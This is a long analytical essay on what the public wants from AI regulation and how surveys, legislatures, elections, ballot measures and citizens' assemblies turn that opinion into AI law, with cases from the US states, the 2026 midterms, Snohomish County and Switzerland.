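A 61 to 39 preference for safety is much less lopsided than the AI Policy Institute's 78 to 8. One reason is that both proposals in each pair were regulations, so respondents never had to choose between some protection and none. Careless answers also pull the results of a conjoint experiment towards 50 percent. About 39 percent of respondents failed a demanding attention check, and people chose the first proposal 56 percent of the time. Respondents who passed the check had slightly stronger preferences.

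The ratings again show why it helps to make people choose. Even the less popular features earned average ratings above the midpoint, so a survey that asked about one proposal at a time would have found support for nearly everything. Chinese respondents rated all the proposals higher than people elsewhere did, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to how people in different countries use rating scales, not to greater enthusiasm.

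Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that AI policy often differs from what citizens want, especially in the United States, where the government has favored innovation, self-regulation and national rules. The evidence for this is good on innovation and reasonable on self-regulation, but it doesn't support the claim about national rules, because Americans had no clear preference between national and international ones.

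That lack of a preference may reflect a disagreement between the parties. Fox News (2026) found in May that six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. A specific agreement might be more popular than "international" regulation in general. After reading arguments on both sides, the AI Policy Institute's respondents supported working with other countries on shared safety standards by 55 to 26. Still, the only two of the seven countries where people did not favor international rules were China and the United States, the two that a worldwide rule would need most.

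Highly educated, high-income people in managerial or professional jobs preferred safety to innovation less strongly than others did. They aren't AI specialists, but most regulators and members of standards committees come from this group. A committee of such people might therefore give innovation more weight than the public would, even without pressure from industry.

### Whom do people trust to decide?

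Americans are much surer that someone should oversee AI than they are about who should do it. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,000 US adults that the research organization RAND ran in March and April 2025. Asked how important it is to monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems, 78 percent gave a rating of six or more out of ten, and 48 percent gave a ten. When asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI, respondents most often chose "none of the above". The other options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership and no oversight.

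Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion. It could also mean distrust of everyone on the list, and the answers don't show which people meant. People who cared more about American leadership in AI were more likely to name an arrangement, which favors the first interpretation, as one would expect this pattern if "none of the above" attracted people with little interest in the subject. More than half of those who named an arrangement chose one of the two partnerships. But running an AI system is a different job from regulating it. Someone might want a company to operate a model and an independent inspector to check it, and RAND's list didn't include an inspector.

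In October 2026, Navigator Research asked Americans whom they trust to regulate AI and let them pick up to three answers. Independent experts from outside government and industry came first with 48 percent, followed by a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration with 33 percent. AI companies and an international organization each got 21 percent, and 17 percent trusted none of those listed. Slightly more than half did not choose independent experts, even though they could pick three answers. The top two answers overlap, since an agency like the Food and Drug Administration employs scientists to judge new products.

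People have less trust in companies that regulate themselves. The AI Policy Institute's respondents preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62 to 24 percent. In July 2026, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* reported that 43 percent of adults thought rules drafted by the industry were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and 9 percent mainly to protect the public. In the same survey, 89 percent wanted an independent review of the most powerful systems before release.

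British opinion is similar. *How do people feel about AI?* (Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute, 2023) found that 41 percent of people thought an independent regulator should ensure that AI is used safely, making it the most common choice. In a second survey of 3,513 people in late 2024, 58 percent chose an independent regulator and the same share chose AI companies (Ada Lovelace Institute, *How do people feel about AI?*, 2025). Adults under 45 leaned towards companies, while those aged 55 and over leaned towards government or independent regulators (NatCen, *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*).

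The 58 percent for companies doesn't necessarily mean that people want companies to write the rules. A car maker is responsible for building safe cars, but it doesn't set crash standards. More than 75 percent of respondents thought it very important that the government or independent regulators have safety powers, instead of leaving control to private companies alone.

The word "independent" matters in Britain too, because many people suspect the government of siding with the industry. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) describes a later Ada Lovelace Institute poll of 1,928 adults, in which 84 percent worried that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI, and 89 percent thought independent regulation important. Parker works for the institute and uses the results to argue for stricter rules. But a poll for Nesta, a British charity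 that promotes innovation, also found distrust of the state. Only 40 percent of people trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, according to *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025).

### Experts, politicians or the people

Some surveys suggest that people would like to decide for themselves. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered US voters, in which voters in both parties agreed that the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI. The poll was for an organization founded by Alex Bores, a politician the AI industry had campaigned against. Billionaires are also an easy alternative to reject, and voters might have answered differently if the choice had been between the public and independent experts.

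Studies of politics in general have made that comparison more often. In 2017, Pew asked people in 38 countries about three ways of governing. In the median country, 78 percent thought representative democracy was a good way to govern, 66 percent said so of citizens voting directly on major issues, and 49 percent said so of experts making decisions according to what they think is best. People could approve of all three, so the figures don't show which they would choose when the three conflict. They do suggest that experts are less popular as rulers than as regulators of a technical subject.

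The political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse argued in *Stealth Democracy* (2002) that most Americans don't particularly want to make political decisions. They want decisions to come from people who have nothing to gain personally, and they want to be able to step in if those people abuse their power. In their survey, 31 percent agreed that government would run better if independent experts made the decisions. Michael Neblo and colleagues replied in 2010 that many people avoid politics because they dislike how it works now. They found that people put off by ordinary party politics were often especially willing to join a serious discussion with their representative. The preference for experts may therefore come partly from dissatisfaction with politicians, and it could weaken if people had a better way to take part.

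Many people would also accept a mixture of decision-makers. *Crafting Policies Together*, by Suárez-Cao and Bianchi, describes their conjoint experiment in Argentina and Chile. Respondents tended to prefer policies that the government had designed with a partner to policies it had designed alone, especially when they trusted the partner.

Some evidence from Spain links trust in experts to support for AI regulation. *Citizens' Preferences for Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Spain* (Miranda Olivares, Plaza-Colodro and colleagues, 2026) reports an April 2025 survey that asked 1,269 people how far they agreed that experts, not the government, should decide what is best for the country. People who strongly agreed scored about 0.8 points higher on a 0–10 scale of support for AI regulation than people who strongly disagreed, after controlling for ideology, age and trust in institutions. Trust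 in the European Parliament was also associated with support for regulation, but trust in the Spanish parliament was not.

Miranda Olivares and colleagues infer that Spaniards see AI regulation as a technical matter that calls for expertise. This goes a little beyond their data, because they did not ask who should write the rules for AI. People who respect experts may instead have taken experts' warnings about AI more seriously.

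The details of a regulator's design could matter to people as much as whether it is called "expert". *Which Agency to Regulate AI?* (Rozas and Pérez-Durán) describes a conjoint experiment in which 1,200 people in Spain compared imaginary EU agencies for AI. The agencies differed in how their management boards and ethics committees represented member states and interest groups, and in whether their decisions were binding. *Designing for trust* (Leidorf-Tidå and König, 2026) uses the same method in Lithuania, the Netherlands, Romania and Sweden to study which groups people want to involve in regulating AI. Such experiments can separate questions that Navigator's list combines. For example, someone might trust an expert agency to advise a minister but not to overrule one, or might trust it only if consumer groups had seats on the board.

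### Congress or the states

Americans also disagree about which level of government should regulate AI. Some politicians and AI companies want Congress to stop states from passing their own AI laws, so that companies don't face 50 sets of rules. In a June 2026 AI Policy Institute poll, 50 percent of respondents said states should be allowed to regulate AI until Congress passes a federal law, 20 percent said states should be allowed to set their own rules, and 16 percent said states should not be allowed to regulate AI.

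The institute adds the last two groups and concludes that 70 percent want states to keep some authority, which is correct for the period before Congress acts. But adding the first and last groups shows that 66 percent don't want states to regulate AI once a federal law exists. Both sides can therefore claim a majority, and the largest group's view depends on how strong the federal law would be, which the question left out. A voter might give up state rules for strict federal ones but not for weak ones.

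People are more clearly opposed to banning state laws without offering anything in return. Congress considered such a ban in 2025 as part of a budget bill. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* found that Republicans opposed it by 50 to 31, even though their party had proposed it. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, was campaigning against the ban. When one of its questions mentioned that the ban could weaken protections for children online, 70 percent opposed the ban. That result is weaker evidence than the Republican split, but the institute's 16 percent figure also suggests that people oppose such a ban.

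### If the public wants experts to decide

Hardly anyone in these surveys seems to want rules made without expert knowledge. The most popular option in the AI Policy Institute's survey was a set of safeguards that only specialists could design, and even the ban depended on researchers to establish when lifting it would be safe.

The surveys also give lawmakers some support for acting before experts agree. In Parker's poll, 89 percent of British adults said companies should not release AI products until they are proved safe, even if this slows things down. Together with the 82 percent of American voters who want proof that AI smarter than humans can be controlled before anyone builds it, this suggests that most people see uncertainty as a reason to delay the technology rather than the rules. Both questions invited agreement, so the figures probably overstate support. Neither question asked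 whether lawmakers should wait while experts disagree about the danger, which would have been a more direct test.

The claim that experts should not decide is weaker. If people would rather leave AI rules to independent experts, a politician who insists on putting every detail to a popular vote is overriding the public's preference. But a survey can't authorize an expert body, which would still need a mandate from a legislature to pass the test of authority, however much people trusted it.

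Trusting experts also doesn't settle what to do when they disagree. A regulator drawn from the worried group in the Forecasting Research Institute's project might refuse to license a model that one drawn from the sceptics would quickly approve. Whoever appoints the experts would then be making much of the policy. People who told Navigator that independent experts should regulate AI may have assumed that the experts would give roughly the same advice, and Navigator's question doesn't show whom people would trust to appoint them.

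It is also unclear whether people want experts to run the tests, decide how much risk is acceptable, or both. To find out, a survey would have to make respondents choose between an agency that sets the limit on risk itself and one that tests models against a limit set by Congress.

Even people who would hand both jobs to experts want those experts to be independent. They have not endorsed committees like the EU's, where many specialists work for the companies being regulated.

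## How elections, legislatures and ballot measures turn opinion into AI law

Even people who want independent experts to regulate AI need politicians to set up the regulator and decide what it may do. Voters influence those politicians through elections. Candidates take positions on some of the issues voters care about most, and the winners bargain over bills. A bill becomes law if enough legislators vote for it and the governor or president signs it. Voters who dislike the result can vote out the people responsible at the next election.

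Lawmakers and voters can pass AI laws without showing that experts agree. A legislature can act on the worried experts' forecasts, the sceptics' forecasts or neither, and courts will generally uphold the law if it respects the constitution. Elected bodies therefore have the right to make the value judgements that expertise can't settle. But a vote in a legislature doesn't show that its members understood the evidence, or that the public supports what they chose. Voters have to accept or reject a candidate's positions as a package, so a candidate can win on food prices and then help write an AI law that most people in the district would reject.

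### How California got SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics for advice on frontier AI. The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, introduced a successor, SB 53, in January 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models*. An early version kept two of the least disputed parts of SB 1047, protection for whistleblowers at AI companies and a public computing cluster. Three advocacy groups that favored AI safety rules sponsored it.

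Polls gave Wiener little guidance on the details. In 2024 the AI Policy Institute had found 70 percent of Californians in favor of SB 1047. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, had described it differently in its own poll and found 28 percent in favor and 46 percent against.

The academics published their report in June 2025. Rishi Bommasani, who had led the call for "evidence-based AI policy", was one of the lead writers. The report took no position on any bill, but it recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Wiener then expanded SB 53 to include similar measures. These were mostly process rules, so the experts didn't have to agree on how likely a catastrophe was.

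Companies and trade groups lobbied over SB 53 all summer. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, while OpenAI had urged Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they followed federal or European rules. A July version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement shortly before the final vote. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* says the law is narrower than California's earlier proposals, which included audits and a "kill switch". The Senate approved the final bill 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025.

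The law requires advanced AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and transparency reports, and sets up a system for reporting critical safety incidents, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and the heaviest duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Violations can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million, according to BillTrack50. That is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company above the $500 million line.

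SB 53 does not specify how likely a catastrophe must be before a company has to hold a model back. Each company describes in its own framework how it will decide, and must then follow that framework. California's legislature had an undisputed right to make this central value judgement itself, but left it to the companies, much as the drafters of the EU code did.

New York's RAISE Act was narrowed in a similar way. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The agreed version dropped the prohibition and cut the maximum penalty to $3 million. But it requires companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days.

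In both states, bargaining replaced a limit on what companies may release with a duty to tell the public and the government more. People who think the evidence supports only process rules will see a sensible compromise, while those who fear a catastrophe within a few years will think companies negotiated their way out of the limit that mattered.

### Washington or the states

Preemption is the power of a higher level of government to override the laws of a lower one. A federal override would spare AI developers 50 sets of rules. It would also avoid a democratic problem, because a California law changes products that people in Ohio use, and Ohioans can't vote in California. Opponents reply that an override without a strong federal law would leave frontier AI almost unregulated. California's legislators have used preemption themselves. As LegiPlex points out, SB 53 overrides city and county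 rules on frontier developers.

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. His December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move since then and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right that a president acting alone cannot erase them. A federal agency can sometimes override state law, but only with power that Congress has given it.

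In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan offered Congress a 269-page draft bill. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years in exchange for mandatory audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

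By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general override of state AI laws, so those laws stood. Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects a law in the first months of 2027 with mandatory testing, government approval of the most powerful models, and narrower preemption than Obernolte and Trahan have proposed. It would need Trump's signature or enough votes to overcome a veto. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible.

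### The 2026 midterms

When candidates talked about AI, they mostly talked about data centers. Campaigns and outside groups had spent more than $45 million on ads mentioning data centers by early September, according to MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated the governor after calling for a pause on new data centers until the state passed laws on their water and electricity use. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat there, wanted to end a data center tax exemption worth a projected $3.3 billion (Ruddock, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, 2026).

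Super PACs focused on AI also spent money on elections. These groups can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counts $72.3 million in spending, about $28 million by groups that wanted light regulation and $44 million by groups that wanted more regulation.

| Network | Main backers | Aim | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
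| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Light regulation and one federal law that overrides the states | Lost all three competitive races it entered |
| Public First | Anthropic | Binding safety rules for frontier developers | Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Making AI industry money toxic for candidates | Every candidate they opposed lost |

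The last two groups beat ten candidates between them. Gage counts 11 wins out of 11 because both groups opposed Husted. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and Gage rightly warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the effect of the Democratic wave. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, so the contest was also not simply the industry against the public.

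The most expensive fight took place in June, in a Democratic primary in New York City. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and that Public First spent about $15 million backing him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is little evidence of whether voters there wanted AI regulation.

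People disagree about how many votes AI changed in November. In an NBC News exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic wins at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

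Hashim's view fits the results better. If many voters had chosen candidates for their position on AI safety, Public First's Republicans should have done better. Voters can also call several issues "major factors" even if none of them changed their vote, and the exit poll combined AI with data centers. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) suggest in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that AI had a less direct effect, by feeding into worries about the economy and about a government that serves the wealthy.

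Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, nevertheless argues that voters backed AI guardrails and that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. The new majority can pass such rules because it won the election, but its claim that voters asked for them is stronger for rules on data centers than for testing of frontier models, which few candidates made central to their campaigns.

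The elections may affect AI law even if AI changed few votes. White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that much of the cryptocurrency industry's power in Congress comes from legislators' fear of its super PACs. A similar fear could stop an AI bill before it reached a vote, even if no ads ran. Hashim expects legislators to be less afraid of the AI industry's money now that the industry has lost.

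### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

Shortly after the midterms, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a federal law in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require frontier developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. He proposes the wait because AI could speed up its own development so much that nobody would have time to check one model before it helped create another.

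Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". He had made the same accusation in October 2025, saying that Anthropic was using fear to get rules adopted and that the resulting state laws were damaging startups.

This argument has some merit. A team of resident evaluators is a much bigger burden for a company with 50 employees than for one with thousands, and a compulsory wait could protect the leading companies from competitors. But Amodei's plan is for frontier developers, and building a frontier model costs far more than most startups can raise. The power to block training would also restrict Anthropic sooner than most of its rivals. Whether such a law favored incumbents would depend on details such as who appoints the evaluators and whether a newcomer has to pay for them before it has a dangerous model. Because Anthropic has an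 interest in the outcome, legislators have reason to check its claims with people it doesn't pay. They have the same reason to check the claims of the investors behind Leading the Future, who stand to gain from light regulation.

### When voters decide directly

Ballot measures let voters decide on a text themselves, without legislative bargaining. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and 40 of the results went against data centers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*).

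*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) describes measures whose wording differed from place to place. Four Ohio towns banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts of power, and five approved outright bans. A Wisconsin community will require voters' approval for any development costing more than $450 million. In Nevada, voters rejected a proposal to allow data centers in one area, and a New Jersey community opposed an advisory question supporting them. The one loss for opponents was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters refused to add an extra review for industrial projects. Because opponents won whether they needed a "yes" or a "no", people's tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes can't explain the results.

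Meta plans a $1 billion data center in Piqua, one of the Ohio towns that approved a ban. The project would have a capacity of up to 1.4 gigawatts, 56 times the 25-megawatt limit that the other four towns adopted. Piqua residents also voted to remove the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported the project.

Most of these votes took place where people were already angry enough to force one, so they don't represent the whole country. They also left out an option that many people like. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, more voters accepted a local data center with safeguards than wanted none at all, but Piqua residents could only vote for or against the ban. Legislatures can seek a compromise, and governors can veto it. MultiState reports that Maine's legislature voted to pause data center construction until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill.

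Local measures can also add up to a national policy that nobody voted for. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45 percent of the country's planned capacity. Such restrictions could slow AI development considerably, even though voters were deciding about water, noise and electricity bills. The restrictions would involve no test of whether particular models are dangerous, and companies could build some of the capacity abroad.

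The main attempt to regulate AI models by ballot measure began after Newsom vetoed another bill in October 2025. The bill covered children's use of chatbots, and OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed it. A week after the veto, Common Sense Media, which had sponsored the bill, filed much of the same language as a ballot measure, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. OpenAI proposed a rival measure that largely repeated existing law, and under both texts the measure with more "yes" votes would win, as CalMatters (2026) reports.

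In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their competing California ballot measures into one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have required chatbot companies to estimate users' ages and banned advertising aimed at children, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026). The merged measure left out Common Sense Media's proposal to let families sue when chatbots cause harm, according to a news story on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. OpenAI agreed to commit at least $10 million to the campaign, The Gentle Light's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Reach Compromise on California Child-Safety Ballot Measure* reports. The sponsors needed about 875,000 signatures. In March, EPIC and other groups asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure. EPIC (2026) objected that it limited families' ability to sue and let a company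 write the rules for harms it was responsible for.

The sponsors had said they might withdraw the ballot measure if the legislature acted. The legislature then passed Adam's Law, which Newsom signed in September. It is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself in 2025 after talking to ChatGPT. The law requires chatbot companies to limit how long minors can use their products and to alert parents when they detect a threat of self-harm, and companies can be held liable if they fail to act (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). That liability makes the law tougher in one important respect than the compromise between OpenAI and Common Sense Media.

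Companies influenced this law too. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon all took part in the talks. Anthropic secured an exemption on the grounds that it doesn't allow users under 18. The ballot measure was still useful, because the prospect of a public vote gave both sides a reason to settle. But the groups that can make such a threat are mainly those that can pay to gather hundreds of thousands of signatures.

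### Do majorities get what they want?

The best-known study of whether American policy follows public opinion is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They used 1,779 survey questions about national policy changes proposed between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether each change happened within four years. For each change, they compared the views of people with average incomes, people at the 90th income percentile and major interest groups.

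Gilens and Page found that average citizens' support for a policy, taken alone, predicted whether it passed. Once they controlled for the views of the affluent and of interest groups, average citizens' support had almost no effect, while the views of those two groups still mattered. They also found a strong bias towards the status quo. Even when about 80 percent of the public wanted a change, it happened only 43 percent of the time.

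Critics accept much of the data but draw different conclusions. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of the middle class and the affluent disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 questions. On those, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle class 47 percent. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that the two groups' opinions are so similar that the statistical method could miss real influence by the middle class. Gilens and Page reply that ordinary people don't have much power if they get what they want only when the affluent want it too.

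For AI, the bias against change probably matters more than the gap between income groups. Large majorities of Americans want safety tests, and affluent people seem to differ from the rest mainly in how strongly they prefer safety to innovation. Congress still has not passed a law requiring such tests for frontier models. Most popular proposals fail even without an AI industry to oppose them, so lobbying by AI companies may not be the reason. States do only somewhat better. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, 2012) examined 39 policies and found that state law matched majority opinion about half the time.

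### Strong authority, uneven judgement

Elections and legislatures pass the test of authority more clearly than any other route, because voters choose the lawmakers and can remove them. The main doubt is that California's voters are effectively choosing safety rules for people in other states.

Judgement depends on what legislators do before they vote. California did fairly well with SB 53, because the governor commissioned a public report from specialists and the bill's author used it. But nothing required the legislature to do this, and much of the bargaining happened in private. One of Forlini's sources on the talks over Adam's Law could not disclose which points were most contentious, so voters can't tell what their representatives gave up or why. Ballot measures do even worse on this test, because voters can decide without hearing from anyone who disagrees.

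The ranking for endorsement is almost the reverse. A general election can't show that people accept SB 53, because most of them have never heard of it. In a ballot measure, people vote on one rule that they will live under, and opponents can explain its drawbacks during the campaign. The votes on data centers are therefore the best evidence that any American public has endorsed a specific limit on the AI industry. But they show endorsement only in those communities, and they don't prove that voters knew how much tax revenue they were giving up.

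The laws that are easiest to enforce rely on things an inspector can check, such as 25 megawatts of power or a published safety framework, but these don't settle the hardest question, which is whether a model is dangerous. Adam's Law aims more directly at harm by requiring "reasonable measures" against outputs such as excessive flattery. Courts and regulators will have to decide which measures are reasonable, with help from experts who may disagree.

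## How citizens' assemblies work, and what those on AI have recommended

An organizer picks the members of a citizens' assembly by lot, and they spend several days hearing both sides of an issue before they vote. This makes them much better prepared than ordinary voters, such as the residents of Piqua, Ohio, who could ban large data centers without first hearing the case for them. But assembly members have much less power, because their recommendations usually go to a government that doesn't have to follow them.

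### From the question to the vote

Organizers first write the question the assembly will answer, which they call the remit. *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* (Carter, Aquino and colleagues, 2024) describes a citizens' jury, which is usually a smaller version of an assembly. The jury had to decide under which circumstances, "if any", Australian health care should use AI, a wording that allowed jurors to answer "none".

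In 2026, Snohomish County, near Seattle, held an assembly on its own use of AI. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* gives the question as "How should your local government use AI?", which assumes it will use AI. According to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), when members saw a list of the AI tools the county already had, one asked why they were there at all. Another had hoped to stop everything but decided this was not an option.

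The organizers then send letters to thousands of randomly chosen addresses. Most people don't reply. The organizers draw members from those who volunteer, so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, education and a few other respects. They often pay members, so that people who can't afford to give up several weekends can still take part. The Snohomish organizers paid members $500 for about 40 hours and provided child care.

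Members spend the first days learning. They listen to specialists, question them and discuss the material in small groups, while facilitators try to stop confident speakers from taking over. Some organizers add exercises, such as one in Snohomish where members acted out a 911 call between a person having a heart attack and an obtuse AI operator. The exercise may have helped members imagine the stakes, but it also made one answer look obvious. The county's actual tool only suggests questions to a human operator.

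In the last stage, small groups draft proposals, the other members criticize them, and everyone votes on the final wording. Snohomish required 80 percent support, or 24 of the 29 votes, so six members could block a proposal. One proposal was that the county should use AI as a tool for employees but not to replace an entire department or type of job. It failed by one vote, with 23 in favor (79 percent).

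A high threshold stops a narrow majority from speaking for the whole group, but it also favors statements that nobody could object to. According to Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, only one Snohomish recommendation was unanimous. It was that the county should use AI only if AI is the best solution once matters such as accuracy and accountability have been weighed. An official who already wants to buy a product will probably conclude that it meets this test, so the recommendation may do little to restrict what the county buys.

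### How the draw works

The draw aims to give every volunteer the same chance and to make the assembly resemble the population, and these aims can conflict. Equal chances are fair to the volunteers and leave the organizers no room to pick favorites. But volunteers differ from the population, and an equal draw would reproduce the difference. If a group makes up a share s of the population and a share v of the volunteers, the organizers have to multiply its members' chances by s/v to give the group a share s of the seats. For example, if graduates are 30 percent of the population and 60 percent of the volunteers, each graduate's chance has to be half of what it would be in an equal draw.

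When an assembly has several quotas, the method of drawing members also affects each volunteer's chance of a seat. Imagine an assembly with two seats, which must go to one man and one woman, one of them young and the other old. Nine young men, nine old women, one old man and one young woman volunteer. There are 81 ways to meet the quotas with a young man and an old woman, but only one way with an old man and a young woman. If a computer picks one of these 82 pairs at random, the old man has a 1.2 percent chance of a seat and each young man has an 11 percent chance.

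A better lottery would choose the old man and the young woman 10 percent of the time, and one of the other 81 pairs the rest of the time. All 20 volunteers would then have a 10 percent chance, and every pair would still meet the quotas.

Real assemblies have dozens of seats and many overlapping quotas, so the best lottery is much harder to find. Older software filled the seats one by one, starting with the quotas that were hardest to meet, and could leave some volunteers with almost no chance of selection. In *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (2021), the computer scientist Bailey Flanigan and colleagues presented an algorithm called LEXIMIN. Quotas often make it impossible to give everyone an equal chance, so LEXIMIN makes the lowest chance of any volunteer as high as the quotas allow, then does the same for the second-lowest chance, and so on.

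Raising the lowest chances of selection can leave a few people with very high chances. If hardly any young men without degrees volunteer, someone who falsely claims to be one might be almost certain of a seat. Flanigan and Carmel Baharav later proposed an algorithm that limits the highest chances as well as raising the lowest.

These algorithms are fair only to people who volunteer. They can't select someone who ignored the invitation, or balance the assembly on a trait that organizers didn't ask about.

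### The Swiss assembly, step by step

The best-documented case is an assembly for French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organized it with the University of Geneva. The Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the number of people at each step.

| Step | People | Share of previous step | Share of everyone invited |
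|---|---|---|---|
| Received a letter | 7,000 | – | 100% |
| Answered a questionnaire about AI | 734 | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Volunteered for all four days | 177 | 24.1% | 2.5% |
| Took part | 40 | 22.6% | 0.6% |

By far the largest loss came at the start, when 6,266 people did not answer. The organizers blame short deadlines and the technical subject, which may have put off people who felt they knew too little about AI. Another 557 answered but did not volunteer. At the final step, the organizers themselves chose whom to leave out, because they had only 40 places.

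People with a degree from a university or a university of applied sciences made up 44.0 percent of those who answered and 49.2 percent of the volunteers (87 of 177), but only 37.5 percent of the members (15 of 40). Among the volunteers, 17 percent of those with degrees and 28 percent of those without became members, so a volunteer without a degree was about 1.6 times as likely to become a member. An equal draw would have produced about 20 graduates instead of 15.

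The organizers had less success with political views. People who placed themselves at 8 or above on a scale from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right) made up 11.2 percent of those who answered, 6.8 percent of volunteers and 8.1 percent of members (three of the 37 who gave an answer). Members also voted regularly in Swiss referendums, so they were probably more interested in politics than their neighbors.

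On the first day, Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, explained how AI works, where it came from, and how much data, computing power and energy it needs. Two members of the national parliament, one from the Centre party and one from the Greens, discussed regulation, data security and Switzerland's dependence on foreign technology. Salathé spoke again on the second day, as did Olga Baranova of CH++, an association that works on technology policy. Members then identified eight groups of issues, which they cut to five on the third day. On the fourth day, they wrote their proposals, with the text on a large screen so everyone could see the edits.

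In their 20 proposals, members asked for a federal office for AI, laws on ethical use with an independent body to audit compliance, and a task force against cybercrime. They also wanted a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, and a right for authors to keep AI from using their work. They asked for more money for sports clubs, scouts and theaters, so that people keep meeting in person.

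Some of these recommendations would be much easier to carry out than others. A government knows how to create an office or fund a theater. To collect the levy, though, it would have to prove which company's product had eliminated which jobs, and the assembly did not explain how. Such gaps are normal after four days' work by people who aren't professional legislative drafters, but they mean that specialists and legislators would still make many of the important choices.

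The assembly had no authority beyond giving advice. No public authority had asked for its proposals or promised to respond to them. EPFL intends to publicize the results and look for ways to bring them into later debates.

### Belgium, Snohomish County and Ireland

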